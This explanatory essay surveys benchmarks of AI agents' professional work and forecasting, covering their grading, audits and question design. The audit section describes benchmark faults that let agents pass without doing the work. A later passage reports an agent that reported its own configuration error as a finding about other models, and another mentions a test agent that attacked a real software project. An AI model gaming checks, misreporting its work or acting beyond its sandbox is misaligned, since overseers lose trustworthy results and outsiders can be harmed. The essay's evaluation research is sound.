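OpenAI designed the benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover far more of the economy. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

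A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must prepare a quote for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent receives a spreadsheet of prices but has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

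Other experts in the same occupation then compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The main score is the percentage of comparisons that the agent wins or ties, so it depends partly on how good the professional's work was, and an agent can earn a tie with mediocre work if the professional's was also mediocre.

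The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model from its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the results. GPT-5 left stray black squares in over half of the PDF files it made. A prompt telling it to check its work removed the squares, reduced other formatting errors and raised its win rate by five percentage points. This improvement required no new knowledge of accounting or law, although a client would also care about such faults.

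Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original paper, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. More recent results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which a language model judges pairs of AI deliverables. The results are given as Elo ratings, which express how often one competitor beats another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives that model a rating of 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. This rating can't be converted into a percentage of human-quality work, because GDPval-AA doesn't compare the models' deliverables with those of professionals.

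Some benchmark builders reject choosing occupations by economic weight. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where very capable models repay their cost. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored 12% at the benchmark's release in November 2026. This selection suits tracking the most advanced models. Someone who wants to anticipate the effect on employment, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023, has a better reason to weight occupations by wages.

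### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses work that already existed. The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They added some work from elsewhere and filtered the collection down to 240 projects. Each includes a brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's deliverable. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

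The researchers excluded projects that required client contact or teamwork, and those that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. This filtering shifted the benchmark towards design, video and audio. Agents are generally weaker at these than at text and code, which helps explain why they score so much lower here than on GDPval.

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A project passes if a majority say yes, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed marking schemes but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

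When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, a rate of 2.5%. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. The failures were often basic. About 36% of AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds when the brief called for eight minutes.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8% on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a rate of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluated before US export controls interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

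Some of the rise came from a better setup. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the original evaluation had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the latest agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each deliverable until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 4% even with more time and better software than in the original evaluation, so better models probably account for much of the increase.

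| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Who or what decides | First top score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Written for an invented company | Programs, with a language model for some tasks | 24% completed (December 2024) | 30.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |
| GDPval | Written by professionals from their own work | Experts in the same occupation | 47.6% wins or ties (October 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
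| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | Majority of three evaluators | 2.5% accepted (October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The 2023 call used hours of expert time as a rough guide to how demanding a task is, an assumption that can also be checked against the project times in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people and found that agents succeeded on the long ones about as often as on the short ones, or slightly more often. Current agents can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Human time may predict difficulty for agents within a field like programming, but it is a poor predictor across such varied work.

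### Human and automated graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders have tried to replace them with language models. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model that agreed with human experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. Such a grader could still consistently favour one kind of work, because the average rate of agreement does not show whether its errors cancel out.

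The Center for AI Safety found this problem when it built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the deliverables in real applications and assessed whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

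Newer models produce better-looking work, which can make its faults harder to see. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. An evaluator can discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry, and the agents that would do the grading are still bad at using 3D software.

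The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order (its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90), so it could help a developer compare versions of an agent. But it would be dangerous to use in an if-then commitment. If a company had promised to act when automation reached 15%, the judge would have triggered the commitment for GPT-5.5 when actual automation was less than half that level.

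Automated grading is more plausible when the answers are mostly facts. In APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of investment banking, consulting and corporate law, a language model checks each answer against a list of specific facts. Brand and Burnham consider this approach reasonable. The best score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor has since revised the tasks, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

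Human grading also has weaknesses. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every deliverable in that round failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators recognise the same successes, though the researchers did recheck every deliverable that passed. Evaluators also spent an average of only 11 minutes on each comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex.

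### What audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the ability being tested, or cannot complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if its grader can mark a success as a failure, or the reverse. Seven of the ten had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

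The simplest example comes from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
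|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent with empty responses passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can pass without doing the work | A score of 100% is possible with no task resolved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Automatically generated test inputs miss many errors | Scores are 31 percentage points too high |
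| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Tests miss important cases | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |
| WebArena (web errands) | Text matching accepts wrong answers | Scores are 5.2% too high |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by exploiting the fault, and does not show that any published score was inflated that much. The WebArena figure is an estimate of how far agents' scores were off. Faults can also lower scores. Some WebArena sites limited how many requests an agent could make, which prevented it from finishing tasks it might have completed.

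The audit covered benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic awards, so it shows that popular benchmarks can be faulty but not how common faults are in general. It also led to a checklist, in which Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the answers. KernelBench, for example, had left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent could read them. The researchers also suggest writing a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and investigating any agent that fails easy tasks or passes only hard ones. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark then in development, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. A builder who doesn't have the resources for a full audit could at least check the score of an agent that does nothing.

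Answers on the open web are harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites that host some of the original deliverables, but another site or an archive may hold a copy. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and about 5% have to be done from a point of view that is now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent that searches the web today can read what happened, which is also how answers leak in forecasting tests.

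### Realism and control

Zhu and colleagues advise freezing a benchmark's environment at release so that every agent faces the same task. TheAgentCompany does this, so a difference between two scores is more likely to reflect the agents. GDPval lets agents search the live web, and two of its public tasks rely on pages that are no longer accessible. Live environments can also put outsiders at risk. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a July 2026 test in which an agent with internet access attacked a real software project.

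Controlling the tasks makes these benchmarks less realistic. *TheAgentCompany* uses fairly straightforward tasks because programs had to grade them, and it leaves out work such as thinking of new products or designing a system. In GDPval, the request contains everything the agent needs to know, while a real employee often has to find out what the manager wants. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. APEX-Agents tries to restore some of the disorder of real work by adding duplicate files and half-finished projects irrelevant to the task, but how much disorder an office contains still had to be decided by hand.

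Bean and colleagues distinguish face validity, which means that a test looks like a reasonable measure of an ability, from content validity, which means that its tasks cover all the important parts of that ability. Benchmarks of professional work nearly always have face validity, because anyone can see that drawing a floor plan is an architect's job. Their content validity is weaker. Even the Remote Labor Index, which uses real projects, leaves out the conversation in which a client sees a draft and asks for changes.

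### From a score to a job

Sceptics conclude that success on such tasks is weak evidence that a company could hand the work over to an agent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on regular tasks from their own workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, and they judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

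Epoch still counted 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those deliverables. The missing work also tended to be the hard part. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject would have had to catch the mistake, and checking for such mistakes can take much of the time the agent saves.

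Brand and Burnham accept that high scores would not mean agents could replace whole professions, but they still expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores improve. They think the effect is likely to resemble what has happened in programming, where people delegate more of the execution and spend more time planning and checking. Patwardhan and colleagues add that testing any technology by its economic effects is slow. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, partly because organisations had to change how they worked, so modest effects today do not show that the benchmarks are wrong.

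There is little direct evidence linking benchmark gains to use at work. Newsroom America reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's economists had connected benchmark gains with faster growth in business use, and that weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models had risen 3.5-fold per active business user since April. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and the number of requests does not measure how much work was completed. Epoch provides a smaller but more concrete example. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

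## Why forecasting is proposed as a test

Two problems recur in benchmarks of professional work: agents may find the answers, and graders may misjudge the results. Forecasting questions avoid much of this because nobody knows the answer when the agent makes its forecast, and the outcome later shows whether the forecast was right. Researchers who build forecasting benchmarks give these reasons, among several others, for choosing forecasting.

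### The builders' case

Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench as a live test, in which they collect forecasts before the outcome exists. Most earlier researchers had tested models on past events that the training data should not cover. For example, "Will a nuclear weapon be detonated in 2023?" is a fair question for a model whose training data ends before the end of that year. But such questions become unusable as companies train new models on later text. The stated end of the training data is also only an estimate, and later stages of training can add more recent information. Developers also have money at stake and may tune a system to known answers, which a live test prevents. Karger and colleagues also gave each team 1,000 questions and only 24 hours, which made it impractical to have people answer them instead.

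A model in a live test can't look up the outcome, but it may still be able to see other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's standard questions are market questions, which come from prediction platforms. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as inflation rates or counts of riots. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied the market forecast when their instructions included it. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of the 122 were identical. A model that copies the market gets good scores, but those scores show almost nothing about its own forecasting ability.

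Forecasting also spares evaluators most of the grading. GDPval relies on slow comparisons by experts, while ForecastBench's software checks the data sources every night and updates the scores. However, a market question may stay open for months, and until it resolves, the software scores each forecast against the crowd's forecast from the day before. A model that is right when the crowd is wrong therefore scores poorly until the question resolves.

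The builders also think forecasting requires a useful mix of abilities. Bastani and colleagues list gathering data, reasoning about causes, thinking in probabilities and combining information, and consider forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) give the example of forecasting, on 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The quarter was over, but the statistics office would not publish its estimate until 13 August. A forecaster could look for monthly figures and business surveys, but would then have to decide how much they imply about the official number.

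There is some evidence that forecasting reflects general ability. Karger and colleagues compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. The correlation was −0.68 (negative because a lower Brier score is better), so Arena ratings accounted for a little under half of the variation in forecasting scores. This doesn't show whether the rest of the variation reflects a distinct skill that the Arena misses or just noise. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier.

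Forecasting also has an unusually good supply of human comparisons. Karger and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to superforecasters and to 500 members of the public, whereas no professionals attempted the office tasks in TheAgentCompany. Forecasts are also useful in themselves. Economic forecasts influence investment and hiring, and forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic prompted lockdowns in early 2020. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), so a machine that matched them would be valuable. That value is a good reason to build AI forecasters, but a weaker reason to think that forecasting scores measure what agents can do on other tasks.

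Open Philanthropy's pages for its three forecasting grants state each grant's purpose in a sentence, without justifying it. But the 2023 call sets out criteria we can use to assess forecasting.

### Forecasting and the three criteria

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks to have construct validity, meaning that scores should track agents' near-term impact on the world. A forecasting score could overstate or understate that impact.

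A program could score well at forecasting without having any impact, for example by copying market prices. Some dataset questions also require little more than a base rate. One from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A forecaster who knows that such records seldom fall in a given month can answer it well.

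A model with a weak forecasting score can also have a high impact. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best agent had a squared error only about 31% lower than that of someone who always answers 0.5, giving a Brier score of about 0.17. GPT-6 Astra was in the leading group on that test and was also one of the two best models on Epoch's workplace tasks. A sceptic who saw only the 0.17 could easily underestimate it.

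One argument for using forecasting as a test is that some people do it for a living. The company Good Judgment sells professional superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. But the profession is small, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that most clients want probabilities for a range of outcomes, with reasons, whereas a ForecastBench answer is a single number. Forecasting benchmarks seem to be fairly valid measures of forecasting, but much less valid measures of economic impact or danger.

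Whether forecasting tasks are consequential depends on what counts as a task. Members of the public in the ForecastBench study had an hour for 20 questions, or about three minutes each, far less than the few hours of expert work sought in the call for its hardest tasks. In a basic commission at Good Judgment, at least 16 superforecasters work on each question, challenging one another's reasoning and revising their forecasts as news comes in, which would easily exceed those few hours.

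An agent's success on any one question would have little consequence, since anyone can be right once. An agent that was reliably accurate across many questions, especially where it had information that market prices didn't reflect, might make a great deal of money, which would bring it close to Suleyman's million-dollar test. An agent that only matched good human forecasters would still make forecasts cheaper, though that effect would be smaller.

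Forecasting does best on the third criterion, a continuous scale. On ForecastBench, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) had a score of 0.101. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.016 Brier points a year, which is slow enough for observers to anticipate further gains.

Differences in Brier score are harder to interpret. Superforecasters scored 0.081, which is 0.02 better than GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues describe this gap in three ways: GPT-4.5's score is 25% higher, the gap is 8 percentage points of the possible improvement over always answering 0.5, and it is smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. All three descriptions are correct, but an employer or a regulator couldn't tell from them what to expect.

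### Does a forecast test agency?

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call requires an agent to pursue an objective in an external environment. A forecasting task can meet this rule if the agent has to act in that environment to reach its answer, even though the answer is only a number and changes nothing. Open Philanthropy counted WebArena as eligible, and WebArena's task of finding the closest café also ends in a short answer.

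ForecastBench therefore only partly fits the rule. Its Baseline leaderboard tests models without tools, which the call excluded, but its Tournament leaderboard accepts systems that search the web or combine several models.

In 2024 there was little sign that research helped models forecast. Karger and colleagues gave some models recent news articles on each question, and their accuracy did not improve. But in October 2026, Wang and colleagues let agents make up to 100 tool calls per question and found that access to documents improved the scores of all eight models. The average gain was 3.4 points on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 0.5 scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100.

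How much a model gained correlated strongly with how many pages it read (rank correlation 0.83) and only weakly with how well it forecast without tools (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. These correlations are rough because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that the score now depends partly on how an agent chooses to do its research, which a test of a chatbot could not measure.

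Wang and colleagues also recorded every step the agents took, so they could see where agents went wrong after finding the right material. Some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and some applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Such errors of judgment would matter in many jobs.

The score also depends on the search engine. In *ForecastGym*, Tao and Li (2026) stored the results that four commercial search services returned for 150 questions and gave each set to the same models. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. If each competitor uses its own search tool, a leaderboard may be ranking the tools rather than the models. Tao and Li solve this by fixing the evidence in advance, but then the agent no longer decides what to search for, which was a large part of what made the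 task agentic.

A forecaster that chooses its own searches still affects only its own information, so a bad search just wastes some time. In TheAgentCompany, by contrast, an agent that gives someone the wrong name changes the environment in which it must finish the task. A forecaster also doesn't have to persuade anyone, repair its own damage, or carry out a plan over several days. An agent that stole billions of dollars would need many of these abilities. Forecasting can therefore test research and judgment, but evaluators who care about execution also need other tasks.

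### Narrow questions

Questions about swimming records have little obvious relevance to someone worried about mass unemployment or catastrophe. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench is narrow even as a test of forecasting, because it covers only yes-or-no questions and leaves out teamwork, updating forecasts and deciding what to ask. When Good Judgment tried using models to write questions, the results relied on data that did not exist, had ambiguous criteria and missed the political context. The company has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, but Bastani and colleagues also list the restriction to yes-or-no questions as a limitation.

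Forecasting skill may not carry over even to closely related questions. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, and a new experiment is under way. Alexander also describes a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In one, from the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

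The builders can reply that no single benchmark covers everything, and that forecasting at least draws on abilities that many jobs require. The correlation with Chatbot Arena partly supports this, because it makes a forecasting score reasonable evidence of general progress. But Karger and colleagues do not connect any particular score to a number of jobs or a level of risk. The conditional forecasts that Open Philanthropy sought in its companion call could have provided that connection.

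### Chance, delay and data lookup

Part of every forecasting score comes from the uncertainty of the events themselves. If every event on a test had a true probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, a forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would still score 0.16 on average. The best agent in the test by Wang and colleagues scored 0.17, but nobody knows the true probabilities of those events, so this could be close to the best achievable score or far from it.

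Chance affects outcomes more in some subjects than in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares how much skilled forecasts improve on always answering 50%. The improvement is 0.04 Brier points for prediction markets on sports, and 0.13 for the top forecasters Metaculus pays as Pros on its own questions.

This is less damaging to comparisons than to absolute scores, because everyone who answers the same questions faces the same uncertainty. But luck can still obscure a small difference. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten Pro forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time.

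Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If 20 systems each independently had a 5% chance of outscoring the superforecasters by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would be lower, because the results of systems that answer the same questions are correlated. ForecastBench reduces the risk by waiting 50 days before it adds a system to the main leaderboard.

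Another difficulty is that answers arrive late. Some of ForecastBench's dataset questions ask about the situation ten years ahead, and companies will have replaced the models long before then. Short-range questions resolve first, so early scores mostly measure the kind of forecast that clients often need least. A developer who changes an agent today may have to wait weeks to learn whether the change helped.

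One reply is to report provisional results, as ForecastBench does on its preliminary leaderboard. The leaderboard lists a system once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days. These early results can be unstable. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, and only one of them still did in April.

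The other reply is to use a backtest, in which agents forecast past events using only what people knew beforehand. Wang and colleagues did this and scored their agents immediately. But a backtest loses the guarantee that no answer exists yet, which was the first argument for forecasting. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a trade-off between live tests, which are realistic but slow, and replays, which are fast but prone to leaks.

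Critics also complain that many questions reward looking things up. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this is true of dataset questions, which require a lot of data and base rates. It considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. ForecastBench gives the two kinds equal weight. Good Judgment doubts that the distinction is so clear. In *Not So Fast*, it cites market questions on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which require sports or climate data.

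How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. If an employer wants to know whether an agent can do a job, it doesn't matter that the agent succeeds by reading more data than a person could. But if the purpose is to find out whether AI has the judgment of a superforecaster, the score can mislead, because an agent can match a superforecaster's score by looking up more data.

### What the expert panel thought parity would mean

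The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, along with members of the public. In a survey whose results were published in February 2026, it asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. It has also asked the panel about a software benchmark from METR, as reported in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

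| Milestone | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

A blog post accompanying the February report described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says this misrepresents them. According to the passages it quotes from the full report, many respondents thought AI excelled at questions with plenty of data and struggled with geopolitical judgment. Others thought that the fixed human score from 2024, the many data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts by AI systems would exaggerate any AI victory. One superforecaster saw the score as a general measure of how well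 LLMs predict compared with the public and with generalists, and did not think it was meant to compare them with superforecasters specifically.

The panel disagreed about whether winning would be easy. Another superforecaster said beating the median would be much harder than being competitive, and expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard" because they require excellent calibration, restraint, and reliability on strange questions.

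The blog post stated that people debate the significance of the milestone but left out the reasons. Without them, "bullish" suggests an admiration for AI forecasting that many respondents did not express. However, superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for the software milestone, which is unrelated to ForecastBench's design. Their early date for forecasting may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of fast progress.

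For a funder who wants benchmarks to change minds, the reasons matter more than the dates, because a panellist who expects AI to win on the grounds that the questions favour it is unlikely to be persuaded by a win. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment responded with much the same objections as before.

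The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, with updated dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. Good Judgment expects that another round in the same format would only restart the comparison. It would prefer an ongoing contest in which people and AI systems publicly update their forecasts on questions proposed by the officials and executives who need the answers.

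## Writing and selecting the questions

A benchmark needs hundreds of forecasting questions because one outcome reveals little about a forecaster. Its builders can copy questions from prediction platforms, fill in templates from data series, have a language model generate questions from the news, or pay people to write them. The choice affects which subjects the benchmark covers, how hard its questions are, and whether a system can get them right without forecasting.

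### How ForecastBench assembles a round

Every night at midnight UTC, ForecastBench gathers questions from nine sources into a question bank. Four are forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Polymarket (where people bet real money), Manifold (where they bet play money) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The software picks heavily traded questions from these platforms, which tend to be better. The other five sources are datasets, such as ACLED, a database of protests and armed conflict. The software turns a data series into a question by inserting a country, company or date into a fixed sentence. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then sorts the questions by topic and removes poor ones.

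Every two weeks the software draws a set of questions from the bank. In the original design it took the same number from each source and tried to spread them evenly over topics within each source. It draws the set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people in the rounds that include them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that developers get the questions at midnight UTC at the start of the due date and must submit their forecasts before that day ends. Each dataset question comes with the latest value of the series, but this is usually ten days old by then, so a system that looks up a newer value has a small advantage.

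A market question requires a single probability, while a dataset question in the original design requires eight, for dates between seven days and ten years ahead. The wording is the same for each date, but the difficulty varies a great deal. For example, one template asks whether a French weather station will be warmer on the later date than on the forecast date. If the forecast date is 28 September, the answer is fairly uncertain for a week later, but almost anyone would say no for 27 December, ninety days later.

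Market questions vary just as much. One question in the round of 28 September 2025 was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Another was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September, a period with only two days left.

Half of the 1,000 questions in the original rounds combined two ordinary questions. The forecaster had to give a probability for each joint outcome: both events happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Suppose a forecaster gives the S&P 500 stock index a 40% chance of reaching a record high and a US recession a 20% chance. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be 8%, but a recession makes a record high less likely, so the forecast for both should be lower.

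Models did badly on combination questions. With these included, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters. The true gap was probably wider, because the superforecasters had answered only the single questions, and Karger and colleagues had to multiply those forecasts together to get forecasts for the combinations.

ForecastBench relaunched in October 2025 with rounds of 500 questions, 250 from markets and 250 from datasets, according to Bastani and colleagues. The old format had the same number of single questions, so the benchmark has evidently dropped combinations of questions, on which models were especially weak. It still used the same nine sources in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

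### Half the bank from one database

Paleka and colleagues drew attention to how the questions in the bank were distributed. The count below comes from the original ForecastBench paper and excludes low-quality questions.

| Source | What the questions ask | Questions in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Whether a type of unrest or violence in a country will exceed its recent average, or ten times that average | 3,220 |
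| Polymarket | Various; about half concern sport | 914 |
| Metaculus | Various; science and technology is the largest topic | 722 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Whether a share will close higher than on the forecast date | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Vaccines, chess rankings and ratings, swimming records | 428 |
| Manifold | Various | 372 |
| FRED | Whether an economic or financial series will have risen | 166 |
| DBnomics | Whether a French weather station will be warmer | 52 |
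| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Various | 19 |
| Total | | 6,402 |

Just over half of the questions, 3,220 in all, came from ACLED, and each followed one of two templates. The first asks whether a country will have more events of some type, such as riots, in the 30 days before the resolution date than its 30-day average over the past 360 days. The second adds one to that average and asks whether the country will have more than ten times the result. For a country that averages four riots every 30 days, the threshold is 10 × (4 + 1) = 50. Without the added one, a single riot would exceed the threshold in a country that averaged zero. Increases of this size are rare, so a forecaster who always answers close to zero will usually be right.

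Each round, however, uses only a sample of the question bank. If the five data sources supply equal shares of the 250 dataset questions, ACLED provides 50, or a tenth of the round. DBnomics would also provide 50, but it had only 52 questions, so nearly all of its French weather stations would appear in every round. Drawing equally from each source removes the skew towards conflict but gives a lot of weight to any small source the builders happened to include.

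Topic labels can also make the coverage look broader than it is. The bank had 297 questions on health and biology, of which 215 came from Wikipedia. The only Wikipedia template for this topic asks whether a vaccine will have been developed for a given disease by a given date. Nearly three-quarters of the health questions were therefore the same question about different diseases, and the answer will almost always be no when the date is close.

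Platform questions are more varied, but they reflect what each platform's users like to bet on. Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. Platforms generally have many questions about American politics and business.

Benchmark builders often try to remove trivial questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that over half of the Manifold questions resolving in each month from July 2024 onwards had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many of these were reasonable questions that had attracted little interest, and questions that resolve quickly are especially likely to fall below the minimum.

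A skewed benchmark can still be useful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures with an unusually large share of dog breeds. Models trained on it still learned visual features that worked on other images. The researchers found little evidence of similar transfer from forecasting benchmarks. A benchmark builder could look for it by checking whether systems rank in the same order on questions from a different source.

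### Questions that people write and choose

FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark, relies much more on human judgment. Metaculus says its own writers "write and curate" the questions, largely avoiding entertainment in favour of events of global importance. The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions (Metaculus, 2026). One asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. Another asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter, and systems had to give a probability distribution over all possible numbers. FutureEval also has multiple-choice questions, which ForecastBench lacks.

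The staff don't write every question, though. Before the spring tournament, Metaculus expected to import most of the questions from its regular feed. For the summer, Metaculus (2026) planned to combine questions from its main site with others written for the tournament. The more consistent difference from ForecastBench is that experienced question writers decide which questions to include.

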